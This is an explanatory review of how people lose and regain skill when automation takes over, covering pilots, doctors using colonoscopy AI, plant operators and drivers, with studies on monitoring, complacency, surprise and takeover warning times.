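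Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

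A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed in the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

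Another figure from the study supports this suspicion. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Such software usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rate in the second period. However, a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the software's help would produce the same pattern. Comparing these doctors with doctors at centres without AI over the same months would help to distinguish the two explanations.

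Even if the AI did cause the decline, it may have changed how the doctors looked at the screen rather than weakened their skill. Three months is a short time for highly experienced doctors to lose an ability, especially while they are still examining patients. A doctor used to the software marking each growth might search less actively, even on a day when it is off. If so, working without the AI on some days was not enough to preserve the habit of searching actively, and a little manual work may not be enough for other operators either.

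### Skills that people never had

An operator who performs poorly during a takeover may have lost the skill or never learned it, and the two problems call for different training. People who have lost a skill tend to recover it quickly. Tatel notes that performance after a long break often starts low and improves rapidly, and MITRE reports an experiment in which people with more original training needed proportionately fewer trials to regain their former level. A short refresher can therefore help these people, but it will do much less for someone who never learned the skill.

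All 16 pilots in the NASA study had learned to fly on basic instruments before they came to depend on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly encouraging results for hand-eye skill may not apply if airlines or flight schools cut back on that early training. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

Learner drivers could face this problem next. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) describes a simulator study by Young and Stanton in which four groups, from novices to advanced drivers, drove with increasing amounts of automation. Automation improved lane-keeping and following distance, and it narrowed the gap between novices and experienced drivers. Young and Stanton warned that a learner may appear competent in an automated car without gaining enough experience to control it manually in an emergency.

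It is often hard to tell whether a skill has faded or was never learned. The right-seat pilot of Air France 447 had nearly 3,000 flying hours, but an airliner handles differently in the thin air at 35,000 feet than near the ground. If he had rarely or never flown it by hand at that height, he had little of that skill to lose. Neither his total hours nor a test of his landings would have revealed this.

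### Manual work on ordinary days

The simplest remedy is to let people do the task themselves when conditions are easy. Both main aviation regulators recommend this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in 2013 encouraging airlines to promote manual flying, and its 2022 advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123) recommends policies and training that include manual flying. EASA, the European regulator, asked airlines in a 2013 bulletin to identify opportunities for manual flying on normal flights, taking account of weather, traffic and workload.

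All three documents are advice, and the binding rules on recent experience are much narrower. In both the United States and Europe, an airline pilot must normally have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which a pilot can do with the autopilot on for most of every flight. The US rules for private flying do reflect that some skills fade faster than others. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but must stop flying on instruments after six months of inactivity.

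Pilots do not always take the opportunities they have to fly manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual practice on passenger flights, and that pilots fear showing up in the flight-data monitoring that airlines use to detect deviations. Leaving the autopilot on spares a pilot the risk of having to explain a slightly untidy hand-flown approach. An airline that wants its pilots to practise therefore has to decide how it will treat the small errors that practice produces.

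The kind of manual flying matters too. In the NASA survey, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The flight director works out which way to steer, and the pilot follows its guidance bars. This practises hand control, but Casner and colleagues doubt that it maintains the skill of scanning the instruments and working out what the aircraft needs. For that, pilots have to switch off the flight director as well. Long-haul crews have a more basic problem, because they make so few approaches. Haslbeck and Hörmann propose giving them extra training or rosters that mix long-haul and short-haul flying.

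Some skills cannot be practised on a normal flight. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners may pass each other with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so crews normally have to let an automatic system hold the altitude. Air France 447 was cruising in this range when its autopilot disconnected.

Practice also has drawbacks. Hand-flying occupies one pilot and gives the other more to monitor, which is a reason to avoid it in bad weather or crowded airspace. A small altitude error is usually harmless but reduces the safety margin, and a less precise descent can burn more fuel. If AI helps a doctor find adenomas, each colonoscopy done without it for practice may miss a growth that the software would have marked. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, although that would train them to recognise adenomas but not to handle the camera.

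Bainbridge's suggestion of a short manual period in each shift suits work that an operator can do by hand without much risk. Some automated metro lines apply the idea by having drivers run certain trips manually. Trains are well suited to this because the signalling system can still stop a train if the driver goes too fast. The main drawback is then a slightly slower or rougher journey, and the metro company can schedule manual trips for quiet times of day. In a chemical plant, manual control might make the product less uniform. Besides preserving skill, manual periods may help people monitor the automation once it is back on.

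Scheduled manual work mainly preserves hand-eye skill and the memory of normal procedures. A metro driver who runs one trip a week by hand gets regular practice at braking into stations, but almost none at working out why a train has stopped in a tunnel. The pilots in the NASA study had flown a lot recently and still struggled with faults, because faults are rare.

### Simulators, and how often to use them

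Simulators are often the only way to practise for rare events, but they need not always be elaborate. Bainbridge argued that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures are enough for learning to recognise some faults. A realistic simulator is needed only for learning fast, accurate reactions. Casner and colleagues suggest that programs on an ordinary computer might be enough to maintain navigation and diagnosis, the skills that suffered most in their study. Pilots could then practise these skills more often than they can get time in a full simulator.

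Emergency medicine has some of the more useful evidence on timing, because doctors and medics may go many months without using a procedure. *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Provider* reports retests of beginners who had learned to open a patient's airway through the front of the neck. To pass, they had to finish within 40 seconds and score at least 9 out of 10 on a checklist. At six months 32% passed, and at twelve months 14% did. In the group tested at 24 months, who had taken a brief refresher several months earlier, 60% passed. The refresher therefore appears to have restored much, but not all, of the skill.

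*Assessing Skill Decay in TEE Post-Simulation Training* (Ablordeppey et al., 2025) studied emergency physicians who had learned in a simulator to examine the heart with an ultrasound probe passed down the throat. After six months, their skills had declined by 41%. Spaced repetition, or practice spread out over time, reduced the loss to 19%.

A 2020 review by Legoux and colleagues covered studies of several emergency procedures. As summarised in IVTeam's *Skill decline after CVC insertion simulation training*, scores had fallen significantly by three months in all four studies that tested people then, and by six months in three out of four. In most studies, people still did better than before training. Hospitals that refresh such skills only once a year are therefore probably waiting too long. In aviation, navigation and diagnosis skills had also deteriorated after four months in the Mengelkoch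 experiment.

The right interval depends on how well people learned the skill and how far the skill can decline before the decline becomes dangerous. A pilot whose approaches are a little less smooth has more margin than a medic with 40 seconds to open an airway. An employer could find its own interval by retesting staff at different times after training and seeing when too many of them fail. These tests may also slow the decline. Tatel found that accuracy, but not speed, lasted longer when people had occasional chances to perform during the break, even if the only chance was an earlier test.

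### Why expected drills fall short

Even frequent simulator sessions may prepare people poorly if they always know what is coming. A pilot at a scheduled check expects an engine failure or a stall, often from a short, familiar list. The drill gives good practice in carrying out the response but little in noticing that something is wrong and deciding which response it needs, which come first in a real takeover.

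In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in routine training. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when an emergency came in its familiar form, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. They knew the procedures, so their difficulty was recognising when to use them.

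The 2014 experiment partly supports this explanation. Seven of its 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for abnormal events in general. The airspeed drill that the Air France 447 co-pilots had practised was also simpler than the real failure.

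Part of the reason may be that people remember better in the setting where they learned. In the 1998 meta-analysis, skill loss averaged −0.94 when researchers tested people under the same conditions as in training, and −2.07 when the conditions had changed. The second figure is based on only four results, so it is very uncertain. But if the effect is real, a pilot who passes a familiar check in a familiar simulator may be much less ready for the same fault on a night flight.

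Since 2019, US airlines have had to teach pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. This training fills a gap that Air France 447 exposed, but an airline could still turn it into another predictable drill. Trainers can make it less predictable by changing the timing of a fault or combining it with a misleading warning. Bainbridge recommended practising on rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Even then, pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, while few expect it in the fourth hour of a quiet night flight.

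## Why do skilled operators stumble in the first moments?

The pilots in NASA's simulator could still fly well by hand but struggled with faults, so being in practice does not guarantee a good takeover. Operators may not know what the system is doing when they take over, or may make movements that suited earlier conditions. They may have stopped checking the automation, or it may have masked a fault. They may also be too surprised to think clearly.

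### Feeling a change and seeing one

In the 1970s, two researchers disagreed about whether people notice a fault sooner when controlling a system or watching it. Young changed how a simple tracking task responded to the controls, and found that people who were only watching took two to five times as long to notice. But in Ephrath's simulated landing, people missed fewer faults and spotted them faster when an autopilot was flying the part of the task that went wrong.

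Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested whether workload could explain the disagreement, since Ephrath's participants had more to do. Five student pilots watched a small screen on which a cursor chased a moving target. The student moved the cursor with a stick in one condition, and a simulated autopilot moved it in the other. The researchers had adjusted the autopilot to be about as accurate as that student.

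Every so often, the computer switched the stick from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, which made the cursor slow to get going and hard to stop. In control-theory notation, the response was (1 − a)/s + a/s², where dividing by s means adding up over time, and a jumped from 0.3 to 0.9. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not pressed it within six seconds, the computer returned the response to normal.

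All five students noticed changes faster when they were in control. But on average they caught only 48% of the changes while controlling, compared with 69% while monitoring, with similar rates of false alarms. Using a measure that combines hits with false alarms, Wickens and Kessel judged the students only slightly less accurate while controlling. Even so, the students may just have taken longer to decide while monitoring and been right more often.

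Workload did not explain the earlier disagreement. When the students had to do a second tracking task with the other hand, they detected changes less well both when controlling and when watching, but they were still faster when controlling. The kind of fault may matter more, because Ephrath's faults pushed the aircraft off its path, which anyone watching could see, while Young's changed how the system responded to the controls.

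A person in control has an advantage with that second kind of fault because they know what they just did with the stick and can compare it with the result. A monitor who sees the cursor swerve cannot easily tell whether the autopilot or an outside disturbance moved it. The controller's hand also starts to move differently as it adapts to the new response. Wickens and Kessel analysed the stick movements and concluded that this extra information from the hand made controllers faster.

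Their five students had each done both jobs, so they may have monitored with knowledge gained from controlling. To avoid this, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, trained three separate groups. One controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate, and their advantage on a combined score was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment.

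The group that had started by controlling also monitored better than people who had only practiced monitoring. Monitoring practice gave little help with controlling, and that small benefit disappeared after the first day. The published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), concludes that monitors with manual experience rely on different cues from monitors without it. Manual practice may therefore help an operator even when the automation does all the controlling.

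These experiments measured how quickly people notice a fault, which is only the start of a takeover. They probably understate how long noticing takes in real work, because participants were waiting for changes that came about every 30 seconds, while a pilot or plant operator may wait months for a fault. They do show that watching closely does not fully substitute for controlling, because the monitors in the simplest condition had nothing to do except watch for changes.

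### Watching without understanding

A person can also see all the relevant information and fail to put it together. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions at five levels of automation, using an expert system, a program that recommends solutions from stored rules. At the first level, people decided without help. At the second, the system made recommendations and the person chose. At the third, the system acted only if the person agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the person objected. At the fifth, the system did everything itself.

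The expert system then failed and people had to decide alone. Those who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand, and people with lower situation awareness were slower. The loss of awareness was mainly in comprehension. People in the automated conditions had still perceived the basic facts but understood less well what they meant for the task.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone making a decision has to work out what each piece of information implies for it, while someone who only has to approve a decision can notice the information without working out what it implies. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Endsley and Kiris measured what people understood and how fast they decided, and inferred from those results how people were thinking.

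Which part of the task the machine does also matters more than how much it helps. Endsley and Kaber found this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In their study, 30 people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While the machine was working, people benefited most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

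Merat and colleagues would call the monitors in the tracking experiments "on the loop", because they had lost only physical control. A driver absorbed in a laptop has also stopped monitoring. When the chime sounds, that driver must work out what the traffic is doing and get used to the steering again, while a driver who has been watching the road only has to get used to the steering.

Driving also involves tasks on several timescales. Merat and colleagues distinguish steering and speed corrections, which take fractions of a second to seconds, from manoeuvres such as lane changes, which take seconds to minutes, and route-finding, which can take hours. Automation can cut a driver off from some of these tasks but not others. A driver who has been watching attentively may know that a van is about to pull out but still steer clumsily round it. One who has been daydreaming with both hands on the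 wheel may steer smoothly but fail to anticipate the van, and so move into its path.

Researchers can measure a driver's physical control fairly directly from the pedals and steering wheel. Monitoring is harder to measure, and researchers usually track the driver's eyes. Merat and colleagues report that drivers look less at the centre of the road and more at other things as automation increases. But eye-tracking does not show whether drivers understand what they see. Merat and colleagues also leave open whether a driver can safely go straight from out of the loop to in control, or first needs a period of monitoring.

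### Movements that suit earlier conditions

Drivers learn from experience how the car responds to the wheel, so they can plan a turn in advance without calculating it. Waiting to see the result of each small movement would be too slow. If the car's response changes while the automation is steering, the driver who takes over starts with a movement that suits the old response.

Speed alone can change the response a great deal. At moderate steering angles, a car's sideways acceleration is roughly v²δ/L, where v is its speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the front and rear axles. If a driver gives up control at 50 km/h and gets it back at 100 km/h, the same turn of the wheel produces up to four times the sideways acceleration. (Most cars respond somewhat less than this formula predicts at higher speeds, because their tyres slip.)

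*Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a real car on a test track. Drivers steered through a lane change, then the car drove itself back to the start. Once the drivers were used to the course, the researchers changed the steering ratio (how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel) to imitate how steering feels at a different speed. The drivers knew about the change, but when they took over, they still steered differently from before and needed time to adjust.

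Being told about a change therefore does not fully prepare a driver, who also has to adjust to it physically. This was a planned manoeuvre on an empty track, so we cannot infer from it how often such errors cause crashes. A slightly clumsy lane change is harmless on a wide track but might not be beside a lorry. Changes in altitude cause the same problem for pilots, and may have made the Air France 447 pilot's first stick movements too large.

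This differs from skill fade. A driver who has steered by hand all morning can still misjudge the first turn after ten minutes of automation if the speed, load or road surface has changed. The remedy is a little time to feel how the car responds now, which more practice the week before would not provide.

### Faults that the automation hides

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can conceal a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose a car's tyre is slowly losing air and pulling the car to the right. Lane-keeping software steers slightly left to compensate. As long as the correction cancels the pull, the car goes straight and the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong.

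Once the pull exceeds the largest correction u the software can make, the car starts to drift and the software signals the driver to take over. The driver gets the car back when the pull, which may have taken ten minutes to build up, is at its strongest. If they hold the wheel straight, as they would in a car without a fault, they remove the whole correction at once and the car swerves.

In 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines were now pushing harder than the right ones, and the autopilot worked to keep the wings level. The crew concentrated on the engine and the aircraft's falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a dive. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the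 engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and cited his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

The instruments showed that the aircraft was beginning to roll, but the autopilot hid how much effort it took to keep the aircraft steady. A pilot flying by hand would have felt that effort through the control wheel.

Young's monitors may have done so badly partly because the faults were hidden. They watched a display controlled by another person, who adapted to each change and so removed the visible signs of it. The autopilot used by Wickens and Kessel did not adapt, so the cursor kept behaving oddly after a change. Many real control systems do compensate, so the people monitoring them may find faults harder to detect than Wickens and Kessel's monitors did.

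People can hide a fault from themselves in the same way. Wickens and Kessel mention McDonnell's earlier observation that people sometimes adapted successfully to a change without realising it had happened. They had corrected the error before they could see it. This is less dangerous than a fault hidden by automation, because they are already making the right movements.

### Trust and checking

People check a system less when they trust it. Researchers call this complacency when people trust the system more than its reliability justifies. Complacency differs from the fatigue of watching a quiet display, because even an alert operator may decide, without much thought, that their attention is more useful elsewhere.

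The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system looked after the engines. The system sometimes missed an engine fault, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between higher and lower for the other. The second group caught more than twice as many of the faults the system missed.

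The first group had apparently learned from the automation's consistent performance that checking was not worth the effort. The effect disappeared when people only had to monitor the engines. So complacency seems to depend on competing demands as well as trust, which is a reason to worry about drivers, who have phones and passengers to distract them.

Checking less is not always a mistake. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers can call people complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how often the system fails and how much time and effort each check takes. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. If a driver looks away for 5 seconds in every 20, a sudden obstacle has a one in four chance of appearing while the driver is looking away.

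The missed fault is still just as dangerous, but this objection does mean that telling people to be more vigilant may achieve little, because looking away has worked on nearly every previous occasion. Each uneventful journey also gives the driver more reason to trust the system, so complacency may grow as the automation improves.

### Surprise

A surprised person has to give up one explanation of what is happening before finding another, and this takes time. Stress also tends to narrow attention to whatever is most noticeable, such as a loud alarm or a single odd reading, though the useful information may be elsewhere. Surprise differs from startle, a brief physical reaction to something like a sudden bang. A quiet instrument that gradually stops making sense can surprise a pilot without startling them.

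In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from expected and unexpected stalls in a simulator. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Lack of skill cannot explain the difference, because the same pilots performed the same manoeuvre in both conditions. The 2013 experiment with unexpected emergencies, by Casner, Geven and Williams, had similar results.

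Neither experiment shows directly that attention narrowed. Pilots may have looked at the right instruments but been unable to make sense of them, or known what to do but done it in the wrong order. The effect may well be larger in a real aircraft, since pilots expect trouble in a simulator.

Surprise makes the other causes worse. A driver who has stopped checking is also more likely to be surprised, and a fault the automation has hidden is more likely to look sudden. Because these causes interact, it is hard to say how much each contributed to a particular accident.

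### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose track of a task when a machine does it for them, then the more the machine does, the worse they should perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It also predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while everything works. The degree of automation depends on how much the machine does and which part of the task it does, from collecting information to choosing an action and carrying it out.

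The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covered 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task, along with either situation awareness before a failure or performance on the same task after the automation unexpectedly failed. The results supported the lumberjack prediction, and situation awareness also fell as the degree of automation rose. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

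This seems to favour a medium degree of automation as a compromise, but the few studies that had tested it systematically had produced mixed results, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Researchers had assumed it was the best choice because it provides some of the benefits of automation while keeping the person partly in the loop.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole control room. A computerised system helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. The crews worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and sometimes a valve failed to close.

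The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Their workload did not change as expected, and they did not handle the failures any worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. Elsewhere, they agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based only on how an individual processes information may be too narrow, since teamwork and trust also affect how people work with automation.

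Wickens, who had worked on the tracking experiments in the 1970s and on the meta-analysis, replied with his colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the valve broke but the computerised procedures kept working. A system that helps people manage faults may well keep helping when a fault occurs, so a proper test would have made the procedure system itself stop or suggest a wrong step.

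Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which operators had to say how important various readings were at a given moment, but not what the readings were. An operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation in normal conditions with its harm in a failure. The crews' ratings of their own difficulties with being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack prediction.

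Wickens and colleagues thought that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a difference. If each comparison rested on eight crews tested both ways, an effect would have to be very large, more than about one standard deviation, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The lack of a significant loss is therefore weak evidence that there was no loss. But the small sample does not easily explain why situation awareness rose, so a critic who dismisses that result has to rely on the objection to the measure.

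Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have since examined several airline accidents and classified the ways automation fails, partly because experiments tend to use much simpler failures than those that occur in real work.

Both sides' evidence supports narrower claims than the titles of their papers suggest. The meta-analysis shows that in fairly simple tasks, more automation can make people worse at handling its failure. Wickens and colleagues concede that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether the findings apply there. The nuclear experiment shows that professional crews can use a good deal of automation without obviously performing worse when the plant develops a fault. It did not test how they would cope if the automation itself failed, which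 is closer to most of the handovers described so far.

Car drivers don't clearly belong to either group. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, they have years of experience with the task. But they usually work alone, get no training for failures after their driving test, and may be doing something else when they have to take over. The nuclear crews worked as a team, and monitoring the plant was part of their job. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about control rooms, carmakers have little reason to expect the same of a driver who is working on a laptop.

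## How much warning does a person need?

A person who has been out of the loop may touch the controls within seconds of a takeover request but take much longer to regain stable control. Most of the evidence comes from cars, because drivers have little time to respond and researchers can stage takeovers in a simulator.

### From the chime to stable control

The driver has to notice the takeover request, look up, get hands and feet on the controls, understand the traffic, decide what to do, act, and stabilise the car. These stages overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard, or brake to gain time before deciding where to steer.

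Most studies define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, often a steering-wheel movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The term has the same meaning in this section, so it excludes the part of the takeover after that first input.

*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* reports a simulator study of how quickly 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 took over from the automation. After a highly distracting drive, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. The last figure shows when drivers were in charge of the car, but not whether they understood what was around it.

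Drivers can act in time and still drive badly. In *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), 32 BMW employees did a visual search task in a simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved aside, revealing an accident that blocked the lane, and the car requested a takeover either 5 or 7 seconds before it would have hit the accident. Other employees drove the same route by hand, without a warning.

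Drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with the 5-second warning and 2.89 seconds with the 7-second one. The longer warning therefore left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre, but they still drove roughly. Peak acceleration, with braking and cornering combined, averaged 5.67 m/s² in the 7-second group, compared with 1.78 m/s² for manual drivers who had the same time to react and 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers who had 5 seconds. Few of the drivers taking over looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. The difference in peak acceleration between the takeover and manual groups was statistically significant with both warnings, but its size is uncertain because the manual groups had only eight and five usable drivers.

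A driver who is watching the road with hands on the wheel may still fail to act. In Gold, Damböck and colleagues' *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, drivers were prompted to monitor the car rather than take over. Two seconds later, a pedestrian or a piece of road-building equipment moved into the lane, leaving four seconds to react. Drivers who were only watching did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, and drivers who also had their hands on the wheel did nothing in 2 of 20. Every manual driver reacted. Some of the others had expected the car to handle the situation, which is understandable because the prompt was only to watch. A researcher who stopped timing when hands touched the wheel would have counted the two hands-on failures as successful takeovers.

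Stabilising the car can take longer than all the earlier stages together. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before a simulated car returned control at 40 mph, just as a traffic jam cleared. The drivers could not take over early. After 50 seconds' notice they sped up sooner, averaging 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph after 5 seconds' notice. The researchers took this as a sign of better situation awareness, although driving faster is only indirect evidence of that.

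With the short notice, drivers who had not been playing a game took up to 25 seconds to settle their position in the lane. Surprisingly, those who had been playing Tetris on a tablet did not have this problem. The game may have kept them alert, or the other drivers may have been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. Pampel and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which stabilisation took up to 40 seconds. Even a little weaving matters in a narrow lane through roadworks, where a car may well request a takeover, though it may not matter on an empty motorway.

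### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why they varied, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

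| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
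| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The rows marked with an asterisk rest on only four or five studies each.

People tend to take over more slowly when they have more warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. With time to spare, a driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. In one study, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over. In another, drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Drivers can therefore be slow because they are being careful, or fast because they are alarmed.

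Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without an emergency in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, a widely reported range. Some of the slower drivers may have been in no hurry, so the upper figure does not show that anyone needed that long. Eriksson and Stanton also found that a secondary task made drivers slower and their times more variable.

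Takeover time depends partly on the kind of secondary task. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel, and moving the arms can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld tasks in cars that may request an urgent takeover, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Tasks that involved only listening or thinking did not clearly change takeover times, but a distracted driver can respond quickly and still misjudge the situation.

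Heavier traffic slows drivers down because they have more to check before they act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues. Young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds.

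Age had no consistent effect in the meta-analysis, even though some studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution, or get less absorbed in other activities. In one study that Liang and colleagues list, however, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61. Few studies have included drivers over 80.

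### Why the average misleads

Most drivers' takeover times are fairly close together, but a few drivers are much slower. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites a review in which drivers sometimes took up to 15 seconds to resume control, even in urgent scenarios.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when it detects a blocked lane. It covers about 253 metres in 7 seconds and 361 metres in 10, so its sensors must recognise the obstacle from at least that far away to give those warnings. If the driver brakes at a deceleration a from speed v, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver must therefore start braking no later than

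T − v/(2a)

seconds after the request, where T is the time budget. With hard braking of 8 m/s², v/(2a) is about 2.3 seconds. The driver then has about 4.7 seconds to respond to a 7-second warning, and 7.7 seconds to respond to a 10-second one.

The young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. With a 7-second warning, a driver who took the average time would stop about 44 metres short of the obstacle. But if the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed times, about one driver in seven would brake too late. With a 10-second warning, the share would fall to about one in 200.

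These shares are only illustrative, because real drivers can steer around an obstacle, the car may already be slowing, and drivers given ten seconds of warning would probably start a little later. But a designer who looked only at the average would think both warnings were long enough.

The slowest drivers are also the hardest to study. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis had only about 20 participants, too few to reveal a response that occurs once in a thousand takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so the average gives some information about slow drivers. But they warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because accidents may come from very rare delays, such as when a driver has fallen asleep.

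### How long should the time budget be?

In a review first circulated in 2025, Liang and colleagues examined 100 articles to find out how much time drivers need and how much they get. Experiments with distracted drivers most often give them 7 seconds of warning, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers' awareness was poor with that much time. On the road, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system gives drivers 10 seconds.

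The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to first act (the takeover time), which would leave an average of 6.00 seconds of the recommended warning to complete the manoeuvre (the buffer). A warning that covered only the takeover time would therefore be less than a third of the recommended average.

The recommendations depend heavily on which warning times researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies in the table, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tried, or a longer one. A team that compares 4 seconds with 7 can find that 7 is better, but not whether 10 would be better than 7. The average buffer of 6 seconds may therefore be too short.

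Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which more warning improves the outcome up to a point and then worsens it. The benefit of a moderate warning over a very short one is well supported, but the evidence that long warnings do harm is weaker. A driver may take an early request for a false alarm and return to the tablet, and in some studies drivers preferred an intermediate interval. But in another study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, and the drivers who had 50 seconds' notice in Pampel's experiment adapted sooner to the changed traffic. A long warning probably does most harm when drivers cannot see the reason for it or do not know how long they have.

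The right warning time also depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Distance matters as well as time, because a slower car needs less road to stop.

### Adapting the warning to the driver

A car could allow for differences between drivers and situations by estimating how long its driver will need to take over and adding a suitable buffer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested the basis for such a system with 57 drivers in a simulator. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds' warning, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. After each takeover, drivers rated their performance and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

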